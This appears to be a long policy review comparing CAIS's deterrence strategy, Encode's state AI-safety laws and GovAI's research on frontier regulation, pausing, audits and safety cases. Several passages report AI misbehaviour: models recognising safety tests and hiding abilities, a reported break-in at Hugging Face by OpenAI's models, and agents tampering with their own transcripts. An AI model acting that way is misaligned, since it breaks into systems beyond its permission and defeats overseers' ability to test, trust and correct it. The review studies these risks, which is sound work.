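In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different way to deal with racing. They argue that countries can keep one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. Krovi called the paper "a call to action" in the CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

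Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country has reason to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it and would endanger everyone if it loses control. The means of stopping the project are fairly cheap. Because the rival can foresee this, it has little to gain from starting. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war between the superpowers.

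The threatened attacks escalate in stages. Spies would first break into a developer's messages and phones. Hackers or bribed employees might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by physical strikes on them and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would rarely be necessary.

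A country could try to protect its project by building the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in afterwards. They conclude that the standoff already exists and needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty.

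They do want governments to make the standoff safer by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and by building large data centres far from cities. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. Governments could also agree on joint off switches. With these measures, the standoff would increasingly resemble a treaty.

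The strategy paper rejects three alternatives. It argues that leaving companies alone would let terrorists acquire dangerous models, and that a single American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would provoke China to attack it or join the race. It also argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because countries would cheat without verification or the threat of force. The objection about cheating works against a simple promise to stop, but it is weaker against the draft treaty MIRI published eight months later, which includes inspections and permits military strikes. MIRI and Hendrycks both rely on the threat of force, but MIRI would have countries agree on the rules first.

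### What the standoff assumes

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a fast takeoff to begin when AI takes over AI research completely, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times faster than a person, for the raw equivalent of a million human researchers. Their argument assumes only a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. They think a country that started this process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

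Deterrence works only if takeoff is neither too slow nor too fast. In a very slow takeoff, no project looks dangerous enough to justify an attack, and in one that takes weeks, a rival may not notice in time. If progress sped up tenfold, a rival that took six months to discover a project and prepare an attack would face a system more advanced than the one it first worried about by five years of progress at the earlier pace. The threat would have to take effect before the recursion began or within its first weeks.

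That requires a starting point everyone can recognize, which may not exist. The strategy paper separates fully autonomous research from the help AI already gives researchers, but companies move from one to the other gradually. *AISN #81*, a September 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company is pursuing recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. By the logic of deterrence, China should already be considering whether to sabotage OpenAI.

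The strategy also assumes that rivals can monitor each other's AI development. Large data centres show up in satellite images, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They report a correlation above 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its performance, so whoever can count a rival's chips can roughly estimate its progress. But a correlation across many models of very different sizes does little to show which of two similar data centres is running a dangerous experiment. Better algorithms would also let a country make progress without visible construction.

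China may have another reason not to attack. Destroying America's best AI work would deprive China of something it can copy, at least until the final step to superintelligence. According to the same newsletter, Chinese companies often copy the abilities of American models by training their own on those models' output. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may also be able to steal the models outright.

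MIRI's researchers share Hendrycks's fear of losing control but doubt that the standoff would last. Barnett and Scher judged that their own version of it, "Threat of Sabotage", carries a high risk of war. Researchers at RAND objected in 2025 that the nuclear comparison is misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens a country that uses its weapons, whereas MAIM threatens one that is still developing a technology. That makes MAIM closer to preventive war. An analysis from IAPS pointed out that the argument depends on China being willing to attack and the United States giving way instead of retaliating.

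The proposals for clear warnings, inspections and remote data centres partly address this criticism, because they would make an attack less surprising and less deadly. Governments would still need to judge well when a project has become dangerous. A government that waits and sees no missiles in a nuclear standoff has lost nothing, but one that waits too long over a rival's AI project may lose its only chance to stop it, so both sides have reason to act early on poor evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff cannot last for decades and describe it as a way to gain time for verification. Its value therefore depends on whether governments use that time to negotiate.

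### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Threats of sabotage do little to deter terrorists, who have no large AI projects to protect. Against them, the strategy paper recommends nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and dangerous models out of their hands, as governments do with enriched uranium. It calls for licensing sales of advanced chips, tracking each chip until someone certifies its disposal, protecting finished models from theft, and requiring AI companies to block dangerous requests.

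The case for secrecy depends on whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders, and Hendrycks and colleagues favor wide access when it helps defenders more. They think attackers have the advantage in biology because a virus spreads faster than scientists can develop a cure. They think the same is true of critical infrastructure because power grids and water systems often run on software that nobody has updated for years. Hendrycks told an audience in 2025 that these outdated systems were "sitting ducks" and that some of the companies that wrote the software had gone out of business. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to defend.

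Competitiveness, the last part of the strategy, covers American chip factories, immigration for AI scientists, secure supplies of drones, and laws for AI agents. It fits awkwardly with deterrence because an America with many more chips is a more alarming rival, and China would find it harder to tell an ordinary expansion from an attempt at superintelligence. The usual defense, that a country which falls behind cannot deter anyone, justifies keeping up with rivals but not obviously pulling ahead of them.

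In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, the CAIS Action Fund turned all three parts into requests to the Trump administration. It asked for more intelligence on foreign AI projects, cyber weapons that could credibly threaten them, mandatory location checks on chips, and more reporting by developers of advanced models. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute might concentrate on enforcing export controls. That could help against smuggling, but it might take staff away from testing American models, one of the few things the federal government does about rogue AI.

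### Evidence on timelines

The Center has not committed to a date for superintelligence, but in July 2023 Hendrycks told Scharfenberg that AI might plausibly be able to build a bioweapon or hack within a year, and could be too powerful to rein in within two. The two years passed without a loss of control on that scale. Hendrycks spoke only of what could happen, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong, but the outcome is a reason to discount similar warnings somewhat.

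The Center has since tried to measure progress toward AGI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and many co-authors defined AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divided that standard into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The total score can therefore mislead, because an AI could reach 90% and still be unable to learn a job over several months.

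The Remote Labor Index, which the Center built with Scale AI and also published that month, tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best system produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. One serious error can ruin a whole project, which helps explain the gap between the two results. If a project has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 83% of the time, it completes about 2.4% of projects. At 95% per step, it would complete 36%. Both results show what the systems of 2025 couldn't do, but they are poor evidence that AGI is far away, because a modest improvement in reliability can raise a low score quickly and the models of 2026 are much stronger.

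The Center's 2026 newsletters express more urgency. *AISN #81* attributes fears of extinction mostly to recursive self-improvement. *AISN #85*, from November, says AI could feasibly become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before a shortage of data centres slows it down.

### How the platform has moved since 2023

The Center's policy recommendations have changed more than its concerns about AI. In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks recommended international coordination and possibly a joint project like CERN. The strategy paper rejects the plan to give one project a monopoly and treats a CERN for AI as a little-discussed variant of that plan. In 2023 he also warned that autonomous weapons could make war more likely. Two years later, he and his new co-authors called AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength, although they still wanted humans to keep meaningful control.

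Some of the shift may come from the co-authors, Schmidt and Wang, who came from the technology industry, and from the intended readers, officials who think in terms of national security. But the shift doesn't reflect new optimism about alignment. Hendrycks expects a full-speed recursion to end in a loss of control, which is close to what MIRI expects from superintelligence. They disagree mainly about what governments would do. MIRI thinks the United States and China could agree to stop and then enforce the agreement, while Hendrycks thinks they will hold back only if each fears what the other would do.

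There are signs of another change in 2026. *AISN #81*, which Hendrycks co-wrote according to the Center for AI Safety's *Archive*, argues that a slowdown by American companies would probably slow Chinese ones too, since they depend on copying. This weakens one of the main arguments for racing. Two months later, *AISN #85* examined local votes on data centres in the midterm elections. Voters had restricted or rejected them in 44 of the 45 completed counts, but the newsletter warns that companies can build elsewhere and improve their algorithms without new sites. It concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on "the development process itself". This is a cautious remark and not yet a policy request, but it returns to the kind of rules that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023 and that the Action Fund's list of priorities leaves out.

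## Encode's state legislation on frontier AI developers

Encode works mainly on state laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Since the veto of California's SB 1047, three states have adopted laws that Encode supported. SB 1047 would have let the state keep a dangerous model off the market, but none of these laws does.

### From facial recognition to frontier AI

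Revanur founded the group in 2020 as Encode Justice. It first focused on how police, courts and surveillance systems used AI, according to InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a profile critical of the group. KTVZ reported that one early member, Damilola Awofisayo, joined after a summer camp's facial-recognition software misidentified her and she received an ID card with another camper's picture. The digital rights group EFF later counted more than 1,000 high school and college students in Encode's chapters across 30 countries.

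In May 2024, the group's platform still focused mainly on present harms. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes 22 demands of governments and companies. Nine deal with deepfakes, chatbots and other threats to public trust, and one of these nine would require labels on political advertising made with AI. The other demands include public assessments of AI systems that affect people's rights, a global fund to retrain workers and a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The year in the title is a deadline for governments, not a prediction of when any kind of AI will arrive.

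The last group of demands addresses catastrophic risk. Revanur and colleagues wanted a global authority to set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor large-scale computing hardware. ControlAI and PauseAI want similar agencies, but theirs would enforce a ban or a pause. *AI 2030* also asked individual countries to track the training of large models, require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable. SB 1047, already before the California legislature, would have put much of this into law.

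### What Encode says about the future

Encode's published warnings give little detail about timing. After the veto of SB 1047, Sunny Gandhi said on Encode's behalf that AI "may soon be used to cause catastrophic harm to society", for example by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). That warning concerns misuse. Encode's mission statement also mentions loss of control, but gives no probability. Encode has no published position on when AI will match humans, how quickly it would improve after that, or whether researchers can solve alignment.

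Encode probably didn't base its case on a forecast of superintelligence because it needed allies. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, worked for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund in 2024. He told KQED that people could support SB 1047 without finding an AI takeover plausible, since hackers might use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The supporters of Encode's next bill included California's labor federation, Mothers Against Media Addiction and several organizations that study extinction risk. A forecast of superintelligence by 2030 would have given many of these supporters a reason to hesitate.

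The bills imply a belief that governments will have several years to learn and respond. Otherwise, it would not make sense to pass a law that takes effect a year after signing and whose reports then inform later laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047. Its three cosponsors were Encode, the Action Fund, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate power. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, adopt a written safety plan, and build the means to shut the model down promptly.

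The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training and testing.

Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public could have cost the developer up to 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later one.

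If alignment is hard, the restriction on internal use may have been the bill's most valuable part. It would have barred a company that discovered its new model had dangerous goals from using that model to design its successor, which is how many people expect a fast takeoff to begin. But the company would have made the risk assessment itself, and a model that hid its goals during testing could have passed. The company could also still have trained a stronger model with human researchers. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a stolen copy could have kept running.

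The bill's standard of care had a similar weakness. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how the developer's safety plan compared with its competitors' plans. If nobody in the industry knew how to align such a model, an inadequate plan could have looked normal.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for large systems even when people used them for basic tasks. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

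### What SB 53 gave up

Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the regulation of frontier models. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener rewrote SB 53, another of his bills, to follow parts of the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the rewritten bill with the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. The Action Fund was no longer a sponsor. In a July press release, Encode AI (2025) described the approach as "trust-but-verify" and said the bill would turn the voluntary promises of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties.

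Lawmakers removed much of the verification before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September version, lists the concessions to opponents. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and they excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers who report a danger are not protected. At least one change broadened the bill. An earlier analysis described a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, whereas the September version counts the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

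Newsom signed SB 53 later that month. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for the framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

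SB 53 gives developers only a narrow duty to report incidents. SB 1047 would have made the theft of a model reportable, but under SB 53 a developer has to report a theft or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if it involved deception of that kind.

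SB 53 gives officials some information about unreleased models. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If alignment is hard, this could be the law's most useful provision, because a dangerous model might do its first serious damage inside the company that built it. But the office has no power to stop the company from using the model, and in a fast takeoff, AI capabilities could advance a great deal between summaries.

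Business groups still objected that the law targeted the wrong companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations pointed to DeepSeek as proof that a fairly small company could build a powerful model, and the governor's experts had made the same point. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added the revenue test, so it is more open to that objection than SB 1047 was.

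### New York and Illinois

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's RAISE Act. Encode was a formal sponsor of SB 53 but says only that it "helped pass" the New York law. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses.

Industry lobbyists then argued that state laws should match, and they won changes that brought the act closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, Government Technology reported. The sponsors kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, before the legislature had enacted all the agreed changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act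 Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Encode says it helped pass this law too and calls it the strongest in the country. The law resembles the other two laws but also requires annual independent audits. It takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

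| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Signed July 2026 |
| Encode's role | Cosponsor | Cosponsor | Helped pass it | Helped pass it |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Published | Published | Published |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
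| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

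The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, helped shape the bill. He acknowledged in an interview with Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything it promised and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

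### The dispute with OpenAI

Encode also uses courts and public campaigns to influence AI companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later planned to convert its commercial arm into a more conventional company. Encode filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the conversion and helped lead Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep the nonprofit in control and secure more money for it. Encode considers the final arrangement, which Delaware's attorney general reviewed, better than the original plan. Encode's effect on the result is hard to measure because the attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the restructuring that Encode lacked.

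In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI served Encode with a subpoena in its legal fight with Musk. Calvin said publicly in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. OpenAI replied that Encode had chosen to enter the case on Musk's side and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies.

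The episode shows how exposed a small organization is when it opposes a company with far more lawyers. Even so, OpenAI backed SB 315 in 2026, a law that Encode and Anthropic also supported.

Encode's other work ranges from present harms to nuclear war. It supported a federal law against deepfake pornography and still runs a coalition against federal attempts to block state AI laws. It also takes credit for a provision in the 2025 defense budget law that makes it US policy to keep AI from compromising nuclear safeguards and to require human action by the president for any nuclear launch. This range is consistent with a group that wants protection against many kinds of AI harm and has not publicly committed to one scenario.

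### The case for starting with disclosure

Companies know more about their models than anyone else, so legislators who want to regulate the risks need some of that information. The experts Newsom appointed compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. If cigarette makers had been required to publish their research, governments could have acted earlier. Published risk assessments and incident reports could similarly provide the evidence for stricter AI laws.

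Disclosure may also stop safety practices from getting worse. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that leading companies already followed most of the bill's requirements, but that competition could tempt them to do less. A legal minimum keeps careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. By Anthropic's account, the law also required leading companies to change very little, which helps explain why AI companies could accept it.

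California's confidentiality rules make the evidence less useful. The public cannot request incident reports or the summaries about internal use. From January 2027, the emergency services office will publish an annual overview of incidents without naming the companies. A serious incident in February might not appear there until the following January, although officials may share reports with the governor and the legislature sooner. Annual publication could be fast enough if AI improves gradually, but not in a six-month takeoff.

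There is better evidence that one law makes the next easier to pass. The day after Newsom signed SB 53, Lima-Strong suggested in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) that other states might copy it. Two did so within ten months, and Illinois restored the annual audits that California had dropped. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework".

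A precedent can also hold other states back, as it did in New York. Lobbyists used SB 53 as a reason to weaken the RAISE Act, and the maximum fine for a first offense fell by 90%. Once companies have adapted to one modest law, they can oppose any stricter one by arguing that it would create a patchwork of rules. Encode's strategy works only if reformers can add requirements faster than opponents use this argument to remove them, and so far results have been mixed.

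For people who expect alignment to be hard, the more serious objection is that a developer can disclose a danger and then go ahead anyway. SB 1047 addressed this. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explained that the public could examine a company's plans and test results, pressure it to do better and, if the danger was serious enough, ask for a court order. SB 53 keeps the public pressure but has no rule that a court could enforce against releasing a dangerous model. Pressure might make a company fix a known flaw, but it is less likely to make a company abandon a valuable model whose flaw nobody can fix.

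Wisor told Dougherty that the next step should be for outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release. A law that made those judgements binding would take the release decision away from the developer and restore much of what California gave up with SB 1047. It would also be much harder to pass than SB 315, which AI companies supported when auditors could only check whether they had kept their own promises. They would have far more to lose from an auditor who could block a release.

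## GovAI's research on regulating frontier AI

In 2023, two researchers at GovAI proposed an auditor whose findings could stop work at several AI companies at once. None of the state laws Encode supported gives anyone that power. GovAI is a research centre that publishes papers under their authors' names, so the proposal is the researchers' own rather than GovAI's. GovAI describes itself through the questions it asks, such as how governments can make AI developers behave responsibly, and doesn't list measures it wants governments to adopt. Any account of its "platform" therefore has to rely on recommendations that recur in its researchers' papers.

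GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, roughly twenty times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Some of its influence comes from training people. About 18,000 people applied for its fellowships that year, and alumni of its programs went on to work at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Senate and Google DeepMind. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, took a senior post at DeepMind while chairing GovAI's board of advisers. The rules in GovAI's *Conflict of interest* bar people with a strong conflict from taking part in a decision or offering an opinion on it.

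### Standards, visibility and licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) sets out the basic plan for regulating general models capable enough to endanger public safety through misuse or accident. Such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of released models, and the abilities tend to spread to other developers and users. A rule that applies only after release may therefore come too late.

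Anderljung and colleagues want a process for setting and updating safety standards, ways for regulators to see what companies are developing, and enforcement that could include licensing. They think voluntary certification could help but doubt that self-regulation would be enough. The strictest rules would cover only a few very expensive projects. The state laws described in the previous section give regulators some of this visibility but don't require licences.

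Markus Anderljung later helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, and his part covers models that pose systemic risk.

Detailed standards can go out of date within months. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles and making them more specific as regulators learn, and in 2025 GovAI researchers proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain. A duty to keep the risk of mass casualties low would remain useful through changes in technology better than a duty to run a specific test. It would also give companies more room to argue that they had complied, so the regulator would need staff who understood the models well enough to challenge those arguments.

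### What experts agreed on and what they missed

GovAI's 2023 survey asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate statements about what companies developing AGI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) reports that 98% agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. Letting rival companies scrutinize one another was among the least popular ideas, but its average rating was still positive, at 0.7.

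The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each respondent could imagine a different threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" and people who already work on AI safety may agree more than legislators would. A later survey that GovAI ran with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked about thresholds directly. Respondents generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholders should set them, but this does not establish where the thresholds should be.

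In another 2025 study, GovAI researchers and their collaborators asked biosecurity experts and professional forecasters to estimate how better language models would affect the risk of an epidemic. Models had already crossed capability levels that the experts had not expected until after 2030, which is a reason to distrust expert forecasts. Experts also disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, notes that many in the field reject the idea.

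GovAI researchers tend to treat such uncertainty as a reason for rules that officials can revise. MIRI starts from similar uncertainty and concludes that developers should stop well before the point where danger might begin. The GovAI approach works only if officials can see mistakes while there is still time to correct them, so it assumes that institutions will have time to learn.

### Compute as a first filter

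A regulator cannot examine every model closely, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine. GovAI researchers have recommended using a threshold of training compute, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Crossing the threshold would lead to tests and reports, which would determine whether the model needed restrictions. In MIRI's treaty, by contrast, no developer may cross the highest threshold.

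Whether a threshold serves as a filter or a ceiling matters most when a harmless model exceeds it. A filter costs the developer some time and money for tests, whereas a ceiling bans the model. Officials can therefore set a filter lower and accept more false alarms. Neither rule covers a dangerous model below the threshold.

A fixed training compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As companies spend more on training, more models cross it, which is why GovAI researchers have forecast how many will exceed various thresholds through 2028. Better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with too little compute to reach the threshold, a problem that PauseAI's and MIRI's limits would share. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to compute each answer, and neither adds to its training compute. Toby Ord, a member of GovAI's board,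 examined what this means for regulation in a 2025 paper.

Once the filter has flagged a model, someone has to convert its test results into an estimate of risk. Luca Righetti attempted this for bioterrorism in a December 2025 report that GovAI summarizes. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%.

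Righetti estimated 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085). Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty. A regulator could use numbers like these to set a limit, but would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Pausing after a failed test

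Alaga and Schuett propose a pause that would begin only when a model failed a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping to develop biological weapons, whereas PauseAI wants a pause to begin now. The model's developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and withhold related research. Other developers would receive a warning and do the same. Work would resume once researchers had analysed the problem and the model had met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one it had failed.

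Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Alaga and Schuett's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer | A stopgap |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | The developers together | Better, but not ideal |
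| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the companies | The auditor | The auditor | Promising and fairly realistic |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The eventual goal |

Competition law is a serious obstacle to the versions without a government order. European law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the US Sherman Act is similar. Rivals who agree to stop developing the same product may look like a cartel, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could promise to pause without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor could pass on the warnings. These arrangements may be safer legally, but they give each company less assurance that its competitors will stop too.

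Companies could also exploit a pause for competitive advantage. A company that had fallen behind might try to trigger one to catch up, and a leader might use one to hold back its rivals. The paper leaves open which models count as "similar". Depending on how broadly the term is defined, a single failed test could halt much of the industry or let most competitors continue.

Alaga and Schuett thought it unlikely that a pause would let China catch up, because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. DeepSeek's success has since undermined the last reason. They were more concerned about a sudden jump in capabilities after the pause. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept falling threefold a year during a one-year pause, the first training run afterwards would match one that used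 three times as much compute before it. To prevent this, the pause would also have to restrict research on algorithms.

The scheme assumes that tests can detect danger before it becomes irreversible. Alaga and Schuett concede that a model might already be so dangerous that pausing its training would not be enough. They also compare some tests to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, because a tester who tries to bring out harmful behaviour might succeed.

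### Safety cases and outside reviews

Tests can reveal dangers but can't prove that a model is safe, so GovAI researchers have also recommended safety cases, which nuclear operators and other high-risk industries already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might claim that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, then support this with test results, evidence that safeguards resist attack, and a plan for monitoring users. The developer bears the burden of proof, as it would under Hendrycks's proposal for evidence of safety before training. If nobody knows how to align a model, an honest developer might be unable to complete the argument, and a strict regulator would then have to refuse permission.

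Other GovAI work concerns companies' existing safety commitments. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, much as the Illinois audits will. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model without them. GovAI researchers have criticized this practice, which could let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. A compliance review would not catch this problem because the company would be following its own framework.

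In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors deep and secure access to private information. They find that even the best outside assessments of AI companies still lack such access, although it is normal in more established industries. Their four levels of assurance range from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

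### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models have learned to tell a safety test from ordinary use. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries, lists this among the review's critical findings because it makes safety tests less reliable. It also makes audits harder to trust. Suppose a test would expose 90% of dangerous models that behaved normally. If the models recognized the test half the time and hid their abilities whenever they did, it would expose only 45%. A second test with the same telltale signs would add little.

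Coordinated pausing uses tests to decide both when work stops and when it resumes. If a model can recognize that it is being tested, the second decision is less reliable than the first. A failed test is still good evidence of danger, so some pauses would start when they should. But work resumes when a model passes, and a model might pass because further training has taught it to hide the problem.

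Alaga and Schuett recommend secret test questions and long evaluations in which people change the tasks as they go. They designed these measures to stop developers from training models to pass the tests. The measures might also make a test harder for a model to recognize, but they would help less against a model that behaved well whenever it could not tell whether it was being tested.

Another reply is to test the people and systems that watch the model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes instructing an AI to sabotage research and then checking whether the company's normal oversight catches it. This tests whether supervision works even when the AI is uncooperative, although an AI that chose when to sabotage research might be subtler than one following instructions.

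Auditors inside a company could also examine records of its models' ordinary work, which the models are less likely to mistake for a test. Those records need protection, because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the break-in at Hugging Face.

The review recommends using several safeguards together, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Alaga and Schuett also present pausing as one measure among many. This is a fair answer to the charge that GovAI's authors rely entirely on tests. It is less convincing against MIRI's objection, because a model that can fool the tests might also evade the other safeguards.

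### Adapting to abilities that have spread

Societal adaptation means reducing the harm from an AI capability once many people have it. It matters because restrictions on a few companies may not work for long. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If a regulator keeps a dangerous model off the market, the public may have little more than four months before anyone can download a comparable one.

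Four months is enough time to fix some software but not to prepare for an epidemic, because even if AI speeds up vaccine design, people still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Chan and Winter's group therefore recommends funding medical defences early and writing emergency plans in advance. Adaptation has a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where defenders can also deploy software quickly.

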